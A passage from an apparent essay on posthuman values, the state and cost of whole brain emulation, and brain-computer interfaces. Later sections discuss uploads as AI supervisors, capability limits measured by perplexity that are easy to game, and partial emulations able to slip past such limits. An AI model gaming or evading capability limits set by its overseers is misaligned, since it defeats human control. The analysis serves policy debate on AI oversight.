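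Gradual change therefore protects attachments only as long as people keep using them. Someone who changed by 1 percent a year, and never felt she had lost anything, could after two centuries find weddings as dull as she would have after a sudden upload. Unlike with an overnight conversion, though, she would have had two hundred chances to notice and stop. Bostrom also allowed that some attachments could rule out the change entirely. If Bloggs's deepest commitment is to his wife, and she desperately wants him to remain human, becoming posthuman may be bad for him, even if it would be wonderful in other ways.

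### Songs that need singers

If scholars found an accurate copy of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, another of Nebel's examples, it would restore nearly everything that was lost, because a treatise can survive for centuries unread. A living tradition of mourning survives only while people practise it, partly because it depends on their bodies. A neighbour hears a voice break and takes up the next verse, and a child learns from her aunt's face when to stop.

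This objection counts heavily against archives and much less against uploads, who would bring the singer's skills with them as well as her songs. People have also revived practices from written records. Hebrew became an everyday spoken language again after many centuries of use mainly in prayer, study and writing. But that revival needed a living community to take up the records, with parents who spoke Hebrew at home and children who grew up speaking it.

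Uploads could form such a community too, with simulated bodies if they needed them. The greater obstacle is that they might have no occasion for the practice, since nobody would hold a wake if everyone had a backup. They could still sing the laments at concerts, much as people now hear a requiem mass without attending a funeral, and might gradually begin to sing them when friends grew apart or deleted their shared memories.

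Scheffler argued in an earlier essay on immigration and culture that cultures survive by changing, so an attempt to freeze one would fail even if everybody wanted it. Nebel makes the related point that some things are meant to pass away. Nobody has a reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, and the same may be true of some songs. Anyone who wants to carry over a culture therefore has to let its heirs change it and accept that they may one day stop practicing it. The villagers can reasonably ask that, if their tradition ends, it ends because people who knew it well chose something else, and not because the last person who could sing it was too busy to teach.

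### Grief, jealousy and cruelty

People envy their siblings and enjoy watching rivals fail, and some take pleasure in causing pain. The case for carrying over human emotion can make all of it sound valuable.

None of the four arguments requires successors to keep everything, and the fact that an emotion is human is not by itself a reason to keep it. Bostrom wanted more *excellent* emotional characters, and noted that people already try to overcome hatred, contempt and irrational fear. Yudkowsky spoke of inheriting human morals and "metamorals", the standards people use to criticise their own morals, and most people condemn cruelty by those standards. Cohen's bias applies only to valuable things, and Scheffler's form of conservatism only to things worth valuing.

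But it would be a mistake to reverse Cohen's principle and count existing evils as worse than they are. Bader shows that this could lead people to adopt worse and worse customs. Suppose a cruel custom has a value of −10 but the bias makes it count as −13. A custom valued at −12 then looks like an improvement. Once adopted, it counts as −15, so the villagers replace it with one valued at −14. After ten such replacements, they have a custom valued at −30. Cohen did not say how his principle should treat bad things, and the safest course is to judge a replacement for cruelty by how much harm it does.

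Grief has the best claim of the three to be carried over, although it hurts. It is how people respond to the death of someone they love, and if the singer had felt nothing when her brother drowned, her neighbours would have wondered whether she had loved him. Bostrom mentions the possibility of minds that never suffer and respond instead to differences between greater and lesser pleasure. Such a mind might register a brother's death as a dip in its happiness and still do what grief makes people do, such as search for his body and comfort his children. Whether it would have lost something depends on whether the pain is part of taking a death seriously or only the human way of doing so.

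Nebel thinks that if people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure but became better at enjoying ideas, the loss would be regrettable in itself, even if they felt better overall. It seems reasonable to hope that people will continue to feel good in the particular ways they do now. This view can extend to grief if one values the capacity for it without valuing every episode. A treatment that helped the singer sleep and eat again after a year of despair would leave that capacity intact, but one that made her indifferent to the next death would not.

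Jealousy is partly fear of losing a person one loves and partly a wish to control them. People differ greatly in how jealous they are, and the less jealous don't seem to love any less, so a successor could probably lose much of its jealousy without losing love. Listeners to songs about jealousy would then have to understand the feeling without having it, as Stapledon's Great Brains came to understand love.

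Cruelty, in the sense of pleasure in someone else's suffering, has no comparable defence. But nobody knows whether engineers could remove it without damaging other traits. It may depend on some of the same mental processes as competitive play, justified anger or dark humour, so a village that lost its cruelty might lose its jokes too. Bostrom's condition that people choose each change freely matters most here, because whoever can edit out cruelty could also edit out grief. The company that owned the singer's computer might regard her three days of mourning as a more expensive fault than cruelty.

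## What has been copied from brains and what uploading would cost, 2008–2026

Nobody has yet uploaded a person, or even a worm. In 1988, Moravec could describe uploading only as a story about a robot surgeon. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap that treated whole brain emulation as a research programme. Researchers would have to map a brain's wiring, learn the rules by which its neurons act and change, and run the resulting model on a computer. They would need both the map and the rules, because the map shows only which neurons connect and the rules aren't specific to any one person.

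Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress 17 years after the roadmap. They found large advances in all three tasks, but fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on emulation.

### Mapping the wiring

To make a connectome, technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986. The first connectome of a whole adult fruit fly brain appeared in 2024 and has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals.

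The table draws mainly on a summary by the same team, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Activity recorded at once | Wiring mapped | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | About half the neurons, in a worm held still | Whole nervous system, about ten times | Basic movement in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch every signal | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished | Basic whole-brain models |
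| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Part of the brain | A female brain, and a male brain with its nerve cord | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About a million neurons in the cortex | One cubic millimetre out of more than 400 | Parts of the visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | Small samples near electrodes | One cubic millimetre out of at least a million | All neurons, much simplified, with guessed wiring |

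Mapping brains has become much cheaper. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 review, puts the cost of the first worm connectome at about $16,500 per neuron and that of recent small-animal projects at about $100. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a cost of one cent per neuron. The slowest step is proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing errors. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check a fly neuron but may need 40 hours for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches. Google Research has released a tracing program that reduces this labour about eightyfold. Schons thinks such advances could make a complete mouse map possible in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the essay he puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading alone would cost at least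 $7 billion.

Even a perfect wiring diagram leaves out much of what an emulation needs. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but not which receptors it contains, and those receptors help determine how strongly it responds. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. Researchers can then stain particular molecules to make them visible.

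### Learning what neurons do

Ideally, researchers would set the numbers in a model by recording every neuron in a living brain. No one has done this for any animal. The worm has only about 300 neurons, but its head swings too fast for current methods to follow, so the best recordings of a freely moving worm capture less than a third of its neurons.

Larger brains produce far more data than anyone can collect. Schons reports that optical methods can now record a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings per second. He estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion readings per second and a human brain 17.2 trillion. The human figure is 860,000 times the present rate. Another obstacle is that the microscopes can image only a short way into living tissue.

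For human brains, researchers will therefore have to infer what neurons do from their structure. To learn how, they need to measure both in the same animal. One team did this with a zebrafish larva, recording about 70,000 neurons during behavioural tasks and then scanning its brain. In a 2021 study cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. But strength is only one of many properties that a model must include, and Zanichelli and colleagues still regard inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

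### What the simulated fly showed

In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model of the fly's brain from its connectome. When they fed simulated sugar signals to the model's taste neurons, the resulting network activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. They had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response.

In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that a model of this kind was controlling a simulated body. The company's video shows a virtual fly walking around a sandpit looking for banana and stopping to groom itself. Andregg listed four ingredients: the graph of connections, the strength of each connection as estimated from its number of synapses, which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a simple model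 neuron. This neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold.

He claimed 91 percent "behavior accuracy", which is hard to interpret without knowing which behaviours count and how close a match has to be. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* criticised the announcement and called for agreed definitions and tests of success. The criticism carries some weight because Carboncopies itself advocates emulation.

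The demonstration suggests that wiring holds a lot of information, since a crude neuron model and a connectome were enough to link sensing to recognisable actions. But Eon's map covered the brain and not the nerve cord, which coordinates a real fly's legs. Other software had to turn the brain's commands into steps, so a viewer can't tell from a lifelike walk how much of it came from the copied brain.

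The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes an example of this problem. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, researchers reported that a network based on a worm's connectome could control a simulated fly's body. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't specify how flies walk, and deep learning had supplied what the wiring lacked.

Later studies avoid some of these difficulties. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), as its title indicates, uses a map that includes the nerve cord and involves no training. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes survive when engineered actuators move the body, but that coordination requires substitutes for missing parts. A connectome therefore seems to reproduce simple responses more readily than the coordination that turns them into skilled movement.

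### Why a frozen brain cannot learn

None of Eon's four ingredients allows a connection to change. In a living brain, neurons respond to their inputs within milliseconds, and the connections between them change more slowly. A busy synapse becomes temporarily stronger or weaker over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. Longer-lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours, and the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones over days to weeks.

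According to a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, most demonstrations include the fast responses but leave out the slow changes. The best worm model can crawl but cannot learn, and it does not represent any particular worm. Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a "minimal" emulation does not require learning either. Schons, however, lists changing connections among the essential parts, and says that no existing model has all of them.

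If the singer were uploaded with her connections frozen, she might recognise a neighbour and begin a familiar lament, because both depend on connections she already has. She could not learn a new verse, change a song because of something that had happened to her, or remember the neighbour's visit the next day. The upload would preserve something of the singer as she was when scanned, but according to the memo, even plausible behaviour would probably last only seconds or minutes.

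### How modelling errors could change a person

Adding rules for change creates a different danger, that the rules might be slightly wrong. The memo points out that small chemical differences affect people's moods and memories. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines interfere with forming memories, and changing one amino acid in an enzyme measurably affects how people think. By contrast, patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The memo concludes that an upload with faulty rules would probably be coherent and recognisable, but her temperament and way of learning would come to differ from the original's, as if she had taken a drug for years.

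The comparison with drugs gives reason to doubt that an accurate wiring diagram is enough to preserve someone's character. The comparison is imperfect because these drugs also affect how neurons signal from moment to moment, so a patient's memory failure doesn't show which process the drug disturbed.

Such errors could also be hard to detect. Suppose the singer's grief would have faded by 0.5 percent a day, but a modelling error makes her upload's grief fade by 1 percent a day. After a week the two levels would be 97 and 93 percent of the original, and nobody would notice the difference. After a year they would be 16 and 3 percent. An upload who passed every test on her first afternoon could be almost indifferent to her brother's death by the first anniversary of the scan. Tests of this kind would also not show whether she felt anything at all.

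To learn the rules that govern how synapses change, researchers would need to watch individual synapses over hours or days. Methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so each sample captures only one moment. The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in many ways, and preserving them at different times. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary. The field would have to pay for most of this only once, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in these rules.

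### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about memory and preserved brains. About 70 percent agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern and strength of its connections. The median respondent gave roughly a 40 percent chance that someone could in theory build a working emulation from the structure of a well-preserved brain. The median dates for successful emulations were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human.

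Specialists in emulation are more optimistic. Schons thinks an accurate model of a fly or a young zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years and a first human emulation by the late 2040s, though he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, which employs one of Schons's co-authors, said human emulation was probably a few decades away. People who choose to work on emulation presumably tend to have more faith in it than other neuroscientists, and another of Schons's co-authors, Philip Shiu, holds equity in Eon Systems. The surveyed neuroscientists may also have had a stricter standard of success in mind.

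Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so even in his forecast the first human emulations would be generic rather than copies of a particular person such as the singer. They might still have human perception and perhaps human feeling.

### The price of a scan

Nobody has yet imaged a whole mouse brain in enough detail, but the memo estimates that 20 electron microscopes would need about four years to do it, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so the memo's estimate for scanning one is roughly 190,000 microscope-years, at a cost on the order of $100 billion.

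With expansion microscopy, one present-day microscope can image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take it some 900,000 years. Faster optics could reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years, at a cost of about $4 billion, but they do not yet resolve enough detail, so this estimate assumes a microscope that nobody has built. Schons extrapolates from the mouse to estimate about $100 billion for a first human connectome and tens of billions for later ones. The $4 billion and $100 billion estimates differ by a factor of 25, and neither includes the cost of repeated staining or failed attempts.

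Both methods require a dead brain. According to the memo, there are physical barriers to scanning a living one, because researchers need to resolve details of about 15 nanometres and hospital brain scanners resolve only about 100,000 nanometres. Light microscopes resolve finer detail, but only to a depth of about a millimetre. No plausible method currently exists for the nondestructive upload Chalmers describes. Engineers are much closer to the destructive kind, which he would hesitate to undergo.

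### The price of an hour

*FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons running on just one reprogrammable chip. Schons describes the nearest attempt for humans, a 2024 simulation at Fudan University that ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain time took ten hours.

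The memo's estimate for a more realistic model depends mainly on memory. A brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and a computer must keep the current state of each one ready for use. This takes 3 to 5 petabytes, or 3 to 5 million gigabytes. The memo measures capacity in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip that holds 80 gigabytes. It takes 20,000 of them as its central figure, and at a rental price of $2 an hour each,

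20,000 × $2 = $40,000 per hour.

At that price, running an upload for three minutes would cost $2,000. The memo also uses a forecast that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If all of them were used only for uploads, they could run 40,000,000 / 20,000 = 2,000 people, or about one in every four million now alive. The table shows how this changes across the memo's range.

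| Chips per upload | Cost per hour | Cost per year | Uploads on 40 million chips | Uploads on 1% of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $175 million | 4,000 | 40 |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | $350 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 40,000 | $80,000 | $700 million | 1,000 | 10 |

These figures are rough, and the memo's author worked out many of them with the help of the language model Claude. The central estimate of 20,000 chips is also somewhat optimistic. Those chips hold only 1.6 petabytes, so the model would fit only if engineers could discard many weak synapses without harming the person, which nobody has tested on a realistic brain model. Schons also arrives at 20,000 processors for a human brain, but he assumes the simplest possible neurons, so the agreement is partly a coincidence. Other methods may need much less computation. The memo cites Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations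 per second could match the work a brain does, which is hundreds of times fewer than the memo allows for copying how the brain does it.

Electricity is another obstacle. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so one upload would need about 14 megawatts, while a living brain uses about 20 watts. Eight billion uploads on the same hardware would use nearly two-thirds as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Uploading could therefore be available to a few people long before it could be extended to a whole population.

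Hanson's economy of copied workers would also have to wait, because wages in his model cannot fall below the cost of the hardware. The memo compares an upload at $40,000 an hour with a human professional at $200. Even if the upload thought five times as fast as the human, the same work would cost 40 times as much. If the price of computing halved every two years, as it roughly did when Moravec made his forecasts, an upload running at ordinary speed would take about 15 years to become as cheap as the human.

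Five times human speed is also about the fastest feasible on this hardware, according to the memo. The computer has to update every neuron 10,000 times per second of the upload's experience. At ten times human speed, each update would have to finish in 10 microseconds, but the calculation alone takes about 11. An early upload would therefore think at most about five times faster than her neighbours, not a thousand times. A three-minute song would seem to her to last 15 minutes, which would be tedious but might not stop her from attending social events with them.

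### Why AI is likely to come first

The memo's author expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. No serious forecast puts human emulation much before the late 2040s. AI progress since then has strengthened the case that artificial general intelligence will come first. In March 2026 leading models scored under 1 percent on *ARC-AGI-3*, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation that people could solve completely. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard version, according to results quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). AI agents also often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the research group Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2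 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task taken from its own work.

Uploads have also become more expensive relative to AI since the memo. It estimated that an AI could write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an upload would need several hours at $40,000 an hour. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about thirteenfold a year. Cheaper chips would make uploads cheaper too, but better ways of training language models would not.

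AI could in turn speed up emulation. Claude wrote some of the code for *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. But the memo argues that even a superintelligent AI could not shorten every step. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to scan and test at least one mouse before they destroyed a human brain. The memo estimates about six months if everything works the first time, but says the work would more likely take over a year.

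A gap of a year or two would be short for someone with a preserved brain, if somebody kept it safe and still wanted to revive her. But by then AI systems, or the people who controlled them, would probably already hold the power that early advocates hoped uploads would have. The singer's chance of being uploaded would depend on whether they were willing to use chips for her.

### Whether emulation matters only if AI pauses

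Some writers on AI risk hope that uploads could help humans through this period. Many copies of trusted people could supervise AI, or an upload could gradually become a superintelligence that still had human values. The memo rejects both plans as too slow and expensive. Its author also doubts that an upload would be more trustworthy than an AI, since researchers can inspect and test AI systems more thoroughly. An inaccurate upload might also be "effectively drunk or insane". Making an uploaded person much more intelligent would change them more than any drug, with less predictable effects on their values.

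The best case the memo can find is a world that has stopped developing AI and needs time to perfect emulation. Suppose such a pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, and emulation takes *T* months. Finishing Δ months sooner makes a difference only if the pause collapses during those Δ months. For a small Δ, the probability of this is roughly

*h*Δ*e*^(−*hT*).

The extra speed is unnecessary if the pause is very stable, with *h* close to zero, and doesn't help if the pause is so fragile that it collapses before anyone can finish. The probability that the extra speed matters is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(*eT*). The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would save about 0.3 months out of 12, so this probability is at most 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9 percent. The author then multiplies a 10 percent chance that uploads would be useful by a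 10 percent chance that governments would manage a pause, and concludes that the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

These inputs are guesses, and the two 10 percent figures are little more than expressions of doubt. The conclusion concerns only the danger from AI during its first years. The memo explicitly leaves aside whether uploads matter in the longer term, so it gives no reason against uploading the singer in 2060.

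### Partial emulations and faster AI

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, makes a more serious objection. It argues that the research leading to a complete and faithful upload is net harmful, even though such an upload might be well worth its risks.

1. Nobody will go directly from no emulation to a complete one. Researchers will first produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how neurons learn or of a small piece of cortex.
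2. If these partial results do not reproduce anything that makes human brains powerful, the project is still far from its goal.
3. If they do, AI developers can copy them, enlarge them, and train them for other purposes.
4. It is much easier to make something capable than to make something that is both capable and human.
5. So the research will probably give AI developers new methods before it produces an upload who could help anyone.

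Machine learning makes the problem worse. Where researchers don't know how neurons change, they may train a substitute that performs well. The result might behave like a particular person for 30 seconds, then diverge as its inhuman learning rules changed it. The singer would face the faulty-rules problem again, and the author worries that the result would also be a new kind of AI.

One reply defends the case for connectomics that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made in 2023. It argues that neuroscientists have already studied the cortex, which contains most of the machinery for learning, in thousands of papers, so a complete wiring map would add little that AI developers could use. The map would be more useful for the deeper regions behind innate drives such as loneliness and compassion, where thousands of small groups of neurons have distinct jobs. Understanding these might help build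 AI that cares about others. The post's author concedes that mapping alone is less dangerous, but answers that a project aimed at a whole person would map the cortex as well, and that publishing the map would make partial emulations easier to build.

Other readers object that AI companies are progressing so quickly without help from neuroscience that a leak would hardly matter. The memo supports this objection with an estimate that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. But the estimate is based on neuroscience's small contribution to recent AI, and the post's author attributes that to emulation not yet having got far enough to offer anything worth taking. The estimate is also for an average research grant, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a project that nearly succeeds.

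The author's best reply is that people who hope for a heroic upload assume brains can still do something important that AI cannot, and a partial emulation could leak that ability. If brains have no such ability, there is little to leak, but an upload would also have no advantage with which to protect anyone. This argument is persuasive against emulation as a strategy for controlling AI, but less so against someone who only wants to survive as an upload and does not need to outperform a machine.

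Some readers hoped to get useful work from short-lived emulations by dividing a problem among many copies, much as Hanson's ems send out copies for a day. The author doubts that copies lasting two minutes could achieve much, finds several hours more plausible, and thinks a month would probably be enough. But a copy that works for a month has to learn, so the dangerous part of the research would still be needed.

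### A limit on AI as time for uploading

One reader proposed banning advanced AI first and funding emulation afterwards. The author replied that emulation research would then become a hidden form of AI research and undermine the ban.

A new proposal from OpenAI raises the same difficulty. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies could raise a limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. This could also allow time to develop uploading, though Altman and Brockman did not present it as a way to do so. AI held somewhat above human level could still trace neurons and design experiments while people used the extra time to test emulations on animals. But with weaker AI, the work would presumably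 take longer than the year or so in the memo, so the limit would have to last longer too.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Partial emulations would probably expose this weakness further. A system built on the cortex's learning rules might predict text badly at first but still be able to master almost anything, so it could comply with the limit.

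The companies would also have to decide how to classify an upload. If the uploaded singer counted as an AI, the limit would apply to her, and someone might have to stop her from improving her own mind. If she counted as a human, companies could avoid the limit by starting from a scanned brain and making it as intelligent as they liked.

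## Augmenting living people to keep pace with AI, 2015–2026

Uploading will probably arrive too late to help anyone keep up with the first highly capable AI systems. Augmentation could start sooner, because surgeons already put electrodes into people's brains. If it worked, people could keep their own bodies, stay in their communities and still follow what the AI systems were doing.

### Two cases for merging

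Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. In a talk in Dubai in February 2017, he said that a computer can communicate at a trillion bits per second, while a person typing on a phone manages about ten. He said this slow link, especially for output from the brain, kept people and their machines apart. He thought a faster link might solve the problems of controlling AI and staying useful alongside it.

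In *The Merge*, Altman based his case for merging with AI on the risk of conflict rather than on speed. He argued that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so the best outcome was a single team whose members care about one another. He believed the merge had already begun, since people take direction from their phones and social media feeds determine how they feel.

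Those examples count against his argument. He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist and was angry and unhappy more often than before. A feed is about as closely tied to its users as any machine has been, but it is designed to meet its makers' goals, so a closer connection would not by itself give people and machines the same goals.

Altman may also see augmentation as only a first step. He told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded into the cloud, which he called the "full-on-crazy version" of merging (Torres, 2026, *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*).

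### What an interface reads and writes

A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a machine and records or changes brain activity. Silverman describes Neuralink's version in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. A surgeon sets the implant into the skull, and a robot inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the brain. For cursor control, the threads go into the motor cortex, which directs movement. The user attempts specified movements while software learns which patterns of brain activity go with each one. The user can then move the cursor by trying to move their hand.

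The implant therefore reads attempted movements, not opinions or memories. Speech implants similarly record from brain areas that control the lips, tongue and throat. Software estimates which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely words. Some of the fluency comes from the model's training on English.

Devices that write to the nervous system are older and cruder than those that read from it. A cochlear implant sends pulses to the auditory nerve, and deep brain stimulation changes the activity of a whole brain region. Neuralink's planned Blindsight device would stimulate the visual cortex of blind people. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink was waiting in January 2026 for permission to test Blindsight in humans and expected the first images to be about as coarse as early Atari graphics.

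With today's best implants, a singer could dictate a lament without moving her lips, but no device can write a new one into her memory, so she would still have to learn it by listening.

### Patients and speeds by late 2026

Reuters reported that Neuralink had 12 trial participants in September 2025 and 21 by January 2026. It had more than 30 by November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start a pivotal trial, in which a company gathers evidence to get permission to sell a device. The trial is for people with severe illness, but the investment research group Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary enhancement once its device has proved consistently safe.

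Researchers measure cursor control by how quickly a person selects targets on a grid. If the grid has 1,024 squares, each correct selection conveys 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. In 2017 the fastest participant in a Stanford-led study reached 3.7 bits per second, four times the previous record (Scientific American). In October 2026 Neuralink announced 11.32 bits per second, or slightly more than one correct selection per second on such a grid. Able-bodied people usually manage 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, so the implant is now faster at this one narrow task. Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, adds that the company had trained an AI model on recordings from more than 50,000 hours of use, which cut some participants' calibration time from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week.

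Speech implants have improved too. Later that month Neuralink reported that a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, had produced 75 words a minute in his first week, with 5.8 percent wrong. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) notes that the figures come from one participant and that the company did not specify the task. A team at the University of California, Davis, has stronger evidence of everyday usefulness. One of its patients used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and 180,000 sentences over 19 months, according to 江流川's *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026). Constantin's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (2026) reports that he works full time with its help.

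The table converts these speeds into bits, assuming five letters per word and one bit per letter, and ignoring errors. English letters carry so little information because most are easy to predict. The typing row comes from *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), whose two participants typed by trying to move their fingers.

| Method | Reported speed | Bits per second |
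|---|---|---|
| Typing by attempted finger movement, 2026 | 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | 62 words a minute, 23.8% wrong | 5.2 |
| Neuralink speech implant, 2026 | 75 words a minute, 5.8% wrong | 6.3 |
| University of California, San Francisco, speech implant, 2023 | 78 words a minute | 6.5 |
| Able-bodied person with a mouse | Target selection | 8–10 |
| Neuralink cursor record, 2026 | Target selection | 11.3 |
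| Ordinary speech | About 160 words a minute | 13 |

### Merge Labs and the search for a gentler interface

Few healthy people will have brain surgery to move a cursor slightly faster. Altman's company, Merge Labs, is trying to remove the need for it. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reported that the company announced itself in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and others. TechInformed gives its reported value as roughly $850 million. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" and notes that Altman co-founded it in a personal capacity.

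Merge Labs wants to read the brain with ultrasound. Electrodes detect only nearby neurons and can scar the surrounding tissue, whereas ultrasound passes through many centimetres of brain and resolves details of about 100 microns. A cube of human cortex 100 microns wide contains perhaps twenty neurons. Ultrasound on its own mostly tracks blood flow, which lags behind the neurons' signals, so the company hopes to add proteins to the neurons that would make their activity detectable by ultrasound.

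The founders have not explained how they would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory's reporter presumes they would use gene therapy, and notes that no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, so early users would still need surgery. Alex Blania, one of the founders, expects the work to take many years.

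Other companies hope to avoid surgery. According to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026), Subsense is developing an interface based on nanoparticles that people would snort, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted for decades that humans will merge with machines, has become an adviser to the company.

### Ten bits a second

Musk assumed that the brain has much more to send than the fingers can carry. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, disputed this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second in almost any task. A fast typist hits ten keys a second, which at one bit per letter makes 10 bits per second. This might only mean that fingers are slow, but they found similar figures where fingers hardly matter. In blindfold contests with a Rubik's cube,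 a champion studies the cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solves it without looking. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible positions, so identifying one takes about 65 bits, and

65 / 5.5 ≈ 12 bits per second.

The eyes take in about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister concluded that thought itself is the limit, and that a telephone would serve Musk as well as a brain implant.

If they are right, there is an upper limit to what a better link can achieve. Let *p* be the share of a task that a person spends getting words out, and *s* the factor by which an implant speeds this up. The whole task then goes faster by a factor of

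1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose the singer spends a minute on each exchange with an AI, 15 seconds of it typing and the rest reading and thinking. Then *p* is 0.25, and even an instantaneous link would make her only a third faster. A paralysed person who spends nearly the whole minute spelling out words would gain far more, which is why the medical case for these devices is much stronger than the case for enhancement.

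The company Paradromics reports a far higher figure for its implant, more than 200 bits per second. It tested the implant in sheep by playing tones and working out from activity in the auditory cortex which ones the animals had heard. The result shows how much information the electrodes can carry, not how fast the sheep could make choices, so it does not contradict the estimate.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied to Zheng and Meister that the brain handles far more than 10 bits per second, because it constantly adjusts posture, balance and grip. This is a good objection to the estimate as a measure of the whole nervous system, and it matters for controlling a robotic body. It supports Musk's argument less, because people don't need to send these signals to an AI to understand what it is doing.

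A more promising reply is that an interface could pick up thoughts before people put them into words. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines looking at a confusing graph while wearing a headband. A model detects her confusion and annoyance, guesses what she would ask for, and tells an AI agent to relabel the lines. This might save her a lot of effort, but if she supplies 20 bits and the model writes an instruction worth 200, the other 180 are its guess about what she wants. As the guesses improve, she will have less reason to check them, and the model will make more of the decisions.

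Even if the estimate is right, it may not matter. Ten bits are enough to choose one of 1,024 plans, and a captain steers a ship with very few words. A slow person could direct a much faster machine if it offered her real alternatives and described them truthfully. But I don't see why this would require an implant, since she could choose just as well by speaking.

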